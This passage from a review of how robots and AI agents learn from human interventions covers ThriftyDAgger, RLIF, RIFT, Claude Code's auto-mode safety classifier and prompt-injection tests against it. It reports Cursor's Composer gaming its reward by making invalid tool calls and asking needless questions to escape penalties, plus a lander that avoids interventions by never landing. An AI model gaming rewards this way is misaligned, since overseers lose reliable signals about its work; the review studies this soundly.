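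The robot asks for help when either score passes its threshold. The person sets a budget, which is the share of time steps at which the robot may ask, and ThriftyDAgger uses it to set both thresholds. With a budget of 1%, it puts each threshold at the level that only 1% of the situations visited so far have exceeded. In the ring task, novelty triggered a request at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, so each was close to the budget but their total was nearly twice the budget.

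The robot regains control when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk score is below the median of its earlier scores. This test is stricter than the one for asking for help, so interventions are longer and less frequent.

After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot completed the ring task alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, where the person chose when to step in. Removing either the novelty score or the risk score reduced ThriftyDAgger's result to 49. Some of ThriftyDAgger's advantage may come from having more human data, because in successful training attempts the person took an average of 43.6 actions with it and 20.3 with HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often, 0.88 times per attempt instead of 1.49. By the burden formula, it burdens the person less than HG-DAgger only if each switch takes them more than about 38 time steps,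 in a task that lasts at most 175.

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With the gates that let robots ask for help, participants played a card-matching game until a robot asked. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots. SafeDAgger asks for help when it predicts that the robot's action would differ from the person's, and LazyDAgger does the same but leaves the person in control for longer. The table gives averages for a session of 350 time steps.

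| Gate | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

SafeDAgger's results show that a learner can also be bad at deciding when a person should step in. Its robots asked for help more than twice as often as people chose to give it under HG-DAgger, and they completed the fewest tasks. When a physical robot routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which method is better.

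A budget also has a drawback, because a robot that must always ask about the top 1% of situations will keep asking even when it can handle all of them. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports a related problem with fixed uncertainty thresholds in a driving simulator. The learner asked for help on a curve it had already mastered, but not when the car in front suddenly turned.

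Their alternative learns from the person when to ask for help. A network gives a score of −1 to the actions the person took, and +1 to the learner's actions where they differ from the person's by more than a set amount. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions differ, so its scores fall and it asks less often. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the burden of takeovers and in learning efficiency. To get its first examples, the method still needs a person to watch some early attempts and choose when to step in.

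These gates all depend on the policy, so they need adjusting as it changes. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, look at the robot's progress instead. They use an existing reward model, which watches the camera images, reads the instruction and estimates from 0 to 1 how much of the task the robot has completed. Two rules decide when to call a person:

- Over the last 75 steps, progress has fallen almost continuously and is at least 0.05 below its highest point. This catches sudden failures such as a dropped object.
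- Over the last 225 steps, progress shows no upward trend. This catches a robot that is stuck, for example because it keeps missing its grasp.

The rank correlation between progress and time measures the trend. It is 1 if progress only rises and −1 if progress only falls. The first rule requires a value below −0.9, and the second requires a value below 0.

On four simulated tasks, the gate could separate failed from successful attempts with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık then used one set of thresholds, chosen in simulation, on four tasks with a real robot arm. They compared the gate with ThriftyDAgger and with Diff-DAgger, which asks for help when the policy's own training error for a proposed action is high. The table shows how often the robot succeeded alone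 before training and after two rounds.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put marker in cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a five-point difference is one attempt. The other two gates often triggered requests for help during attempts that were going well.

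Reward-DAgger reacts only after progress has stalled or reversed, so Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık consider it less suitable for high-risk tasks and for failures that are hard to undo. It would also be of little use for the mug and the laptop, because a robot carrying coffee over a keyboard makes steady progress towards its destination until the coffee spills.

### Language agents that ask for help

Language agents already decide when to involve a person by stopping to ask questions. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. These figures do not show whether the questions were necessary or came at the right moments.

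Guo and colleagues tested whether a model can predict when a person will step in. At each step, the model was given the web page, the history and the agent's next proposed action. The researchers left out the hands-off users, who never stepped in.

People intervened at only about one step in seven, so a model that always predicted "no intervention" would have been right 85.3% of the time while missing every intervention. The best model, with 27 billion parameters and extra training on CowCorpus, was also right 85.3% of the time, but it found some of the interventions. Its F1 score for them was 0.302. F1 combines the share of real interventions a model finds with the share of its predicted interventions that are real, and a perfect score is 1. Predicting an intervention at every step would have scored 0.257. Three commercial models without the extra training scored between 0.198 and 0.286,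 but they date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Despite this modest accuracy, people seemed to like the result. The researchers built the predictor into a web agent so that it asked for help only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people used the new agent, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the original. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, and they were the four of the original 20 participants who accepted an invitation to return. The ratings measured people's impressions of control, effort and speed, not whether the agent made fewer mistakes.

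Predicting when a person will intervene is also different from predicting when an agent needs help, because agents can fix many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 recordings of agents using websites and desktop applications. Three researchers, helped by two language models, marked where each error began and whether the agent later resolved it. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors, of which agents resolved 725 without help. Agents resolved 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Half of the recoveries took no more than two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the longest took 78.

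If a person had stepped in at every error, the agent would therefore have solved about half of those problems without help. Waiting a few steps would avoid many of these interventions, but it would also let the remaining errors continue, and some do lasting damage immediately. An agent might restore a deleted directory three steps later, but it can't recall an email. On Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies use its models, Claude judged that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. A gate could require approval for those actions and give the agent time to recover from errors in the rest.

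Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor to distinguish the two kinds of error as they occur. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that agents would not resolve, depending on the model running the agent. They did not intervene, so it is unknown whether acting on these predictions would help. Fixing individual errors also doesn't guarantee success. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks in which they resolved every error, 18.0% of those in which they resolved only some, and 20.6% of those in which they resolved none.

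### A separate reviewer decides

An agent cannot ask about a mistake it does not recognise, and a person watching it may stop paying attention. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode by default, in which another language model reviews the agent's actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that reviews only some actions. Reading and searching files needs no review, nor does editing files inside the project, where the user can inspect and undo changes. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier that allows or blocks them. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same information before making the final decision.

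The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain instructions an attacker hid in a web page or file. The classifier checks each action against more than 20 rules, such as those on mass deletion and sending data to outsiders, and against what the user requested. For example, "clean up my branches" does not count as permission to delete a whole batch of them.

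When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. So the classifier usually issues the correction itself and rarely passes control to a person.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. In a separate set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what employees wanted, the two stages together missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

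The configuration directory could be lost in the same way. The classifier would receive a request to remove unused files and a command that removes files. Unless the programmer had mentioned the deployment system, nothing in the classifier's input would show that the system needed those files.

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with the manual approval it would replace. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may also read it more carefully.

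Many users had already reduced the number of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run the command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

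| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers found almost nothing that the classifier missed. If they had reviewed every command alongside it, the catch rate would have risen only from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. The testers' decline resembles the vigilance decrement, although they had to respond to every prompt instead of just watching.

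Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. But the study was large, the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, and the testers could not prepare for a task they did not know about. It is good evidence that people who approve a long series of prompts will overlook an obvious danger.

It is weaker evidence about programmers protecting their own work. The testers had no project to lose, and they may have felt that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A programmer who knows that the deployment system reads the configuration directory also has information that neither the testers nor the classifier had. An agent's real mistakes tend to look like reasonable steps towards what the user asked for, so they may be harder for a classifier to catch than a planted command that looks dangerous at first glance. The 89% is therefore not an estimate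 of how often auto mode would catch real mistakes. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Evidence from real use agrees with the tester study but is harder to interpret. Anthropic used a model to check sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026 for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The model detected such harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample also included only flagged sessions, from users who had agreed to share their data.

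Two outside companies tested deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded when the newest models ran without permission checks, so most of that resistance came from the models rather than the gate.

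The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. A programmer who relied on it completely would need other protection, such as backups or an agent without access to live systems.

### Reviewers that judge the whole attempt

Auto mode reviews one action at a time for danger. A reviewer can also watch a whole attempt and judge whether it is worth continuing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, built one for coding agents from simple rules, such as "a tool call has failed and the agent has tried the same action before". A single match proves little, because successful attempts contain some failed and repeated actions too. The system therefore accumulates evidence in the way a gambler accumulates winnings. It starts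 at 1 and, at each step, multiplies its total by

exp(λX) / (1 − p + p·exp(λ))

where X is 1 if a rule matches and 0 if none does, p is roughly how often rules match in attempts that need no help, and λ sets the size of the bet. It steps in when the total reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerance for false alarms. With p = 0.1, λ = 1 and α = 0.05, each match multiplies the total by about 2.3 and each step without one by about 0.85. Four matches in a row would take the total past the limit of 20.

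They tested it with a small agent on SWE-bench Lite. Stopping attempts that looked hopeless saved 34% of the tokens and raised the share of correct solutions among those the agent still produced from 18.3% to 21.6%. The reviewer also stopped 13.6% of the attempts that needed no intervention. That may be acceptable when its only job is to save computing time, but it would be a nuisance if a programmer had to leave other work for every false alarm.

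Language models are prone to the same fault when they choose when to help. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had four models act as a teacher watching a student, a smaller language model, solve problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once. On average, the models stepped in on 90% of problems, after seeing only 18% of the reasoning. Two of the four stepped in on at least 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Telling them to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

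The researchers gave 25 people the same job on 30 of the brain teasers. The people stepped in 74% of the time, compared with 94% for the models. They typically waited until about three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, while the models stepped in after about a quarter. People were also less likely to give away the answer. The models' help was useful overall. Across all three subjects, 25.5% of their interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one.

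When the models could read the student's whole attempt and knew whether the answer was correct, they stepped in on fewer than 3% of the problems the student had solved. They had trouble judging unfinished attempts, which is what a reviewer of a working agent always has to do. A narrower question makes the reviewer's job easier. Auto mode's classifier only has to decide whether one action is dangerous and unauthorised, but without the second stage it would still block one harmless action in twelve.

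## What does an interruption tell the learner, and what does silence tell it?

HG-DAgger learns from what a driver does after taking the wheel, but doesn't use the timing of the takeover. That timing is evidence about how the machine was behaving just before. Periods when the driver didn't intervene are evidence too, provided the driver was paying attention. Roboticists have developed several ways to learn from this timing, some of which need no corrective demonstrations.

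### Bad before a takeover, good enough otherwise

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, assume that a supervisor has a rough standard of acceptable driving. While the robot meets it, the supervisor does nothing, even if they would have driven differently. When the robot falls below it, they take over. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), uses this assumption to label every recorded step:

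- The robot's steps are good enough, except for those shortly before a takeover.
- The robot's last steps before a takeover are bad.
- The supervisor's own steps are examples to copy.

The learner then fits a function that scores every action in every situation, and the robot always takes the action with the lowest score. Good-enough actions must score no higher than a fixed threshold, and bad ones must score above it. The supervisor's action must score lower than any alternative in the same situation. HG-DAgger imposes only this last requirement. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy trained that way can copy the supervisor's recoveries well and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require them.

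Somebody has to decide how many of the steps before a takeover count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 for a one-tenth-scale model car because the car planned its movements that far ahead. Sirius only leaves such steps out of training, whereas EIL teaches the robot to avoid them.

The model car had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. Behaviour cloning never managed it, even with 1,680 steps of human driving. HG-DAgger managed it with 223 steps and EIL with 311, so EIL's extra labels did not save the driver any effort, although they had in simulation. They did make the car drive more smoothly. HG-DAgger's car weaved because most of its training data consisted of abrupt recoveries. Its jerkiness, a measure of how quickly the steering angle changes, was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver.

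How readily the supervisor steps in also affects what the car learns. In simulation, a supervisor who intervened at the slightest fault kept the car from the varied situations it needed to learn from, while one who hardly ever intervened gave it too little to learn from. On the real car, the researchers told the driver to intervene as consistently as possible and did not test the effect of inconsistency.

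*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends the evidence from an intervention forwards in time instead of backwards. The system predicts where the robot would go if it repeated its current action, and shows that path to the supervisor. If the supervisor intervenes, the system assumes that the same correction would be better than the robot's action in each of the next L predicted situations. If L is too small, the training data miss many of the dangerous situations. If L is too large, the system recommends the correction where it no longer fits, such as swerving to avoid a car that has long since passed.

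### Learning from the interruption alone

Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has identified a bad situation, but a car that copies the driver will only learn to brake late and hard. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use this example in *RLIF* to argue for learning from the decision to intervene, however good or bad the actions that follow.

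RLIF, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, gives the learner a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. It gives no reward for completing the task. After intervening, the supervisor can control the robot for a few steps. Those steps enter the training data, but the learner does not have to imitate them.

The penalty falls on a single step, but reinforcement learning passes it back to earlier ones. If an action leads to an intervention k steps later, its value is −γᵏ, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, an action that makes an intervention inevitable ten steps later has a value of about −0.90. The learner will therefore choose an action that avoids the intervention if it can find one.

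Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on three simulated tasks, with simulated supervisors whose own skill at the task ranged from very good to very bad. The table gives the average results across supervisors, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

| Task | RLIF, interventions based on judgement | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 54.1 |
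| Walking on two legs | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 44.5 |
| Hopping on one leg | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 64.8 |

On the hopping task, a supervisor who scored only about 15 trained an RLIF learner to 108.0 and an HG-DAgger learner to 25.2.

A learner can overtake its supervisor like this because Luo and colleagues separated the supervisor's ability to act from its ability to judge actions. The supervisor chose its own actions with one policy, but decided when to step in using a separate estimate of how good each action was. A clumsy supervisor could therefore be an excellent judge, and RLIF learned from the judgement. When the researchers made the judgement less accurate, RLIF's results got worse. Whether real supervisors judge so much better than they act will depend on the task.

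Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. Within six rounds and 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres every time. After seven rounds, it unfolded a piece of cloth in 95% of attempts.

### When silence counts as approval

RLIF treats a step without an intervention as the best possible result, while EIL treats it as good enough. Neither method accounts for the different reasons a person might not intervene.

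Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the person's choice. Someone watching a robot usually can't see its next movement in advance, so they have to rely on what they expect it to do. In the model, they compare that with what they would do themselves:

probability of intervening = Φ(value of own action − value of expected robot action − c)

The constant c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

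Suppose the owner expects the robot to carry the mug straight over the laptop, and c is 1. If the mug is full, taking it around the laptop might be worth 3 more than the expected movement, so the owner intervenes with probability Φ(2), or 98%. If the mug is empty, the difference might be only 0.5, and the probability is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. If the mug is full but the owner is across the room, c might rise to 3, and the probability falls to 50%.

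When the owner sits beside a full mug and does nothing, the learner can be fairly sure they did not expect the mug to pass over the laptop. If they had, they would have stayed still only 2% of the time. An owner across the room would have stayed still half the time even if they had expected it, so their inaction gives the learner little information about the route.

MILE jointly trains two networks, one for the policy and one for what the person expects the robot to do. Together they learn to predict when the person steps in and what the person then does. Uninterrupted steps can therefore improve the policy without training the robot to copy its own earlier actions.

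MILE reached 80% success at putting an eight-sided block through a matching hole with a real robot arm, after four rounds of three attempts each. The imitation methods it was compared with improved little. In simulation, MILE did at least as well as HG-DAgger, RLIF and Sirius on all four tasks, but the simulated supervisors followed the same formula that MILE assumes.

A study with ten people gives more direct support for the formula. Korkmaz and Bıyık found their model predicted interventions better than a rule that always predicted no intervention, and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. But they had first shown each person three of the robot's attempts, so the participants knew roughly what to expect. The formula also treats each moment separately and cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

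A programmer's silence is better evidence that a coding agent's action is safe when the programmer is paying attention. Suppose one deletion in ten is harmful, and programmers never interrupt a harmless one. If the programmer would catch 98% of the harmful ones, an uninterrupted deletion has only a 0.2% chance of being harmful. If the programmer would catch 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment, the chance is 8.8%. If the programmer is away, it is still 10%. A learner that counts silence as approval in all three cases will learn some harmful deletions from the second and third.

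A person who is paying attention may still stay silent because they can't judge what they see. A programmer who doesn't know that the deployment system reads the configuration directory, for example, may watch the agent delete it and see no reason to object. To learn from silence, a developer would need to record whether the user was looking at the agent's work and estimate how often that user notices that kind of mistake, perhaps by planting a few mistakes as Anthropic did.

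### The lander that never lands

A learner can avoid every intervention and still fail at the task, even if the supervisor is attentive and every intervention is justified. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) explains why with a geometric argument.

They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies act as coordinates, so every policy is a point, and all the possible policies together fill a shape with flat sides. The intervention rate is a weighted sum of the coordinates:

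intervention rate = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in situation s, and φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor then intervenes. A weighted sum like this is always lowest at a corner of the shape, along an entire edge or across an entire side.

Suppose a robot has only three options: carry the mug over the laptop, carry it around the laptop, or never pick it up. A policy can mix these in any proportions, so the set of possible policies is a triangle with one option at each corner. If the owner intervenes only when the mug is above the laptop, the intervention rate is zero all along the edge between "around the laptop" and "never pick it up". The interventions rule out most of the triangle, but they give the robot no reason to prefer carrying the mug around the laptop to never picking it up, or the reverse.

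Interventions can identify a single policy if the supervisor steps in whenever the robot's action differs from the best one. If the supervisor objects to only one dangerous action, a great many policies avoid intervention equally well. Pronovost and colleagues therefore measure how informative a supervisor is by comparing the policies that minimise interventions. The wider the gap in task performance between the best and worst of these policies, the less informative the supervisor.

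They demonstrate the problem with Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. A simulated supervisor stopped the craft only when it was descending too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the craft learned to stay away from the ground, so the supervisor had no reason to stop it, and it never landed.

Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from an earlier policy that already has some idea of the task, usually because it has learned from demonstrations. At each step, the learner receives

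−(intervention) − ω × (difference from the earlier policy)

The first term is −1 if the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The weight ω is small (0.001 for the lander), so avoiding interventions usually comes first, and closeness to the earlier policy decides among the policies that avoid them. If the earlier policy steers toward a landing but comes down too fast, the nearest policy that avoids interventions is one that lands more gently.

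Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with RLIF on the lander and two simulated walking and running robots. Their simulated supervisor intervened when an action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin. RLIF did well when the margin was small, because the interventions then ruled out almost everything except good policies, but it did worse as the margin grew. RIFT improved on its earlier policy across the range of margins, and its lead over RLIF was largest when the interventions were weak and the earlier policy was good.

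They also made the lander's supervisor unreliable. The table shows how often the trained lander succeeded. RLIF's results varied a lot between runs, with margins of error up to about 25 points.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Intervenes 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 90% of the steps that call for intervention | 45% | 99% |
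| Misses 99% of those steps | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops 90% of good attempts | 67% | 91% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good attempts | 59% | 61% |

Missed interventions did little harm to RIFT because they were random. They reduced the average penalty but left it attached to the right actions. A supervisor who always overlooks the same mistake would remove the penalty for it entirely, and more data would not restore it. Mistaken stops did more harm because they cut attempts short, so the learner had no data on what would have happened next.

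Ending an attempt can itself also act as a penalty. When training assumed that no reward could follow a stop, the lander learned to avoid stops even with the penalty for them set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues prevented this by adding an estimate of the reward the rest of the attempt would have earned.

RIFT depends on the earlier policy containing information that the interventions do not provide. When RIFT started from a policy trained only to avoid interventions, the success rate stayed near 50%. Staying close to the earlier policy also preserves any bad habits that supervisors do not notice. If a coding agent already tends to delete files that no code refers to, and its users rarely find out, RIFT would do little to correct this. All the supervisors in these experiments were programs, so it is unknown how well RIFT would learn from people.

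### One log entry, several meanings

The lander's supervisor had only one reason to intervene, but people who use coding agents have many. Suppose three programmers each press the interrupt key while an agent is tidying their repository. The first has waited ten minutes while the agent reruns every test after each small change. The second sees the agent using a naming convention that the team dropped last month, a change that none of the files mention. The third sees that the agent is about to delete the configuration directory. In all three cases, the log shows a tool call followed by an interruption.

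RLIF would penalise the latest tool call in all three cases, but only the third programmer objected to what that call would do. The first wanted the agent to run the tests less often. The second knew something the agent didn't, so a penalty might only teach the agent to avoid renaming files. Such errors would probably be common, since fewer than a third of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample supplied missing context or corrections.

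The user's next message does not always explain the interruption. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a user asked an agent to update a README file, and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word. A learner would have to compare the request with the commands to work out what had gone wrong.

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes an automatic reviewer for coding agents that can intervene in two ways. It can withhold an action and send the agent feedback so that the agent revises its own plan, or it can pause the work and ask a person for missing information, permission or preferences. The reviewer's training labels use hindsight, including how the attempt turned out and whether the agent could have recovered without help. In the repository example, the second programmer's interruption would call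 for a question, and the third programmer's would call for a different plan.

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) looked inside language models for the causes of interventions. They gave each agent a list of three items and a one-line request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam. The agent could act or ask a question. They used each request with two different lists, keeping the wording the same. In one list only one item fitted the request, and the other list made the request ambiguous.

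The overseer was a fixed rule designed to imitate a human supervisor. It was given the item each request referred to, and when the agent asked an unnecessary question, it intervened and supplied the correct action. To check the rule, a person judged 60 episodes without seeing the answers. The person's judgments agreed with the rule's at 0.90, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

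The study needed models that sometimes asked unnecessary questions and sometimes acted directly. Only five of 13 model families qualified, and the models tested from them had 2 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five asked a question for 84–90% of the clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so for 36%.

Zavattari and colleagues used the overseer's labels to find a pattern of activity in each model that indicated whether it was about to ask a question or act. Changing that pattern just before the decision turned 72–100% of unnecessary questions into actions. Four of the models already represented the request as clear when they asked an unnecessary question, so training them to recognise ambiguity better would probably not help. It might help Phi-4, which showed signs of uncertainty when it asked unnecessary questions. The overseer had given both kinds of unnecessary question the same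 label.

The researchers then trained each model on the overseer's corrections and on the model's own replies from episodes where the overseer had not intervened. One version adjusted all of the network's layers, which is ordinary behaviour cloning, and the other adjusted only the layers around the decision. To pass, a run had to cut both interventions and the overseer's total workload by at least half. It also had to lose no more than ten of about 100 useful questions and no more than five points on a test of general ability. The table shows how many runs passed.

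| Model | All layers | Decision layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Most of the failed runs failed because the model stopped asking useful questions as well. When only its decision layers were trained, gemma asked no questions and acted on all 100 ambiguous requests. Like the lander, it had learned to avoid one kind of intervention without learning the task. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting which kind of training would suit a model, but both failed when the team tested them on new models.

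They also found a fault in the software around the models. In 45–67% of episodes, three models repeated a question that the user had just answered. The software had left that question out of the text the models read. When the researchers added it, the problem disappeared in both models they retested. A developer who had trained on those interventions would have been trying to fix a software bug by changing the model.

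These were small models doing very simple tasks. The overseer checked every training episode against the correct answer, so its silence was about as reliable a signal as possible, but training on its labels still gave mixed results. Silence in logs from real users would be much less reliable.

### Training assistants on their users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains models on how its users respond to them. Its Tab model suggests the user's next edit, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

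0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A Tab model that never suggested anything would avoid every rejection but miss the positive reward for suggestions that users wanted. RLIF has no equivalent of that reward.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

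Composer, Cursor's coding agent, also learns from its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that converts users' responses into rewards and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Cursor gave no margins of error and did not report interruptions separately. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewarded, so they are weak evidence that the code was better.

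Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing the work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. This is close to what happened with the lander, except that the users were real. The proportion of responses containing edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Asking was sometimes right, so Cursor could not penalise every question. Zavattari and colleagues had the opposite problem, because correcting unnecessary questions made some of their models stop asking necessary ones.

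Most of Composer's users currently respond to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect that, as agents take on longer tasks, users will return only every few hours and judge the finished result. That judgement may be clearer than a reaction to a single edit. But it will also cover many actions that the user never saw, so the lack of an interruption will not be evidence that those actions were acceptable.

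## How does a robot work out what a correction was meant to change?

Unlike an interruption, a push on a robot's arm or an edit to an agent's code shows a better alternative, but the person may not have intended every change the correction makes. If a push lowers and tilts the mug a robot is holding, the robot has to work out whether the person wanted the mug lower, tilted or both.

### Turning a push into a new objective

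Losey and colleagues treat a push as evidence about θ, the list of weights in the person's objective. The robot starts with an estimate of θ and plans the trajectory that scores best under it. When someone pushes the arm, the robot takes four steps:

1. It estimates the trajectory the person wants by bending its planned trajectory in the direction of the push. The start and end stay where they were.
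2. It adds up each feature along the planned trajectory and along the bent one.
3. It shifts its weights in proportion to the differences.
4. It plans a new trajectory with the new weights.

The third step uses this rule:

new θ = old θ + α × (features of corrected trajectory − features of planned trajectory)

The constant α sets how far the weights move. The rule follows from two assumptions: the corrected trajectory should score better than the planned one, and the new weights should stay close to the old ones. If ΔΦ is the difference in features, the robot looks for the θ that maximises

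θ · ΔΦ − ‖θ − old θ‖² / 2α

The first term grows as the corrected trajectory scores better relative to the planned one, and the second penalises large changes to the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule.

Suppose the robot measures the mug's height above the table, its closeness to the laptop and its tilt. The owner thinks the mug is too high and pushes it down. All the weights start at 0, and α is 0.1.

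| | Height | Closeness to laptop | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned trajectory | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| After the push | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| New weights, updating every feature | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| New weights, updating only the most changed feature | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

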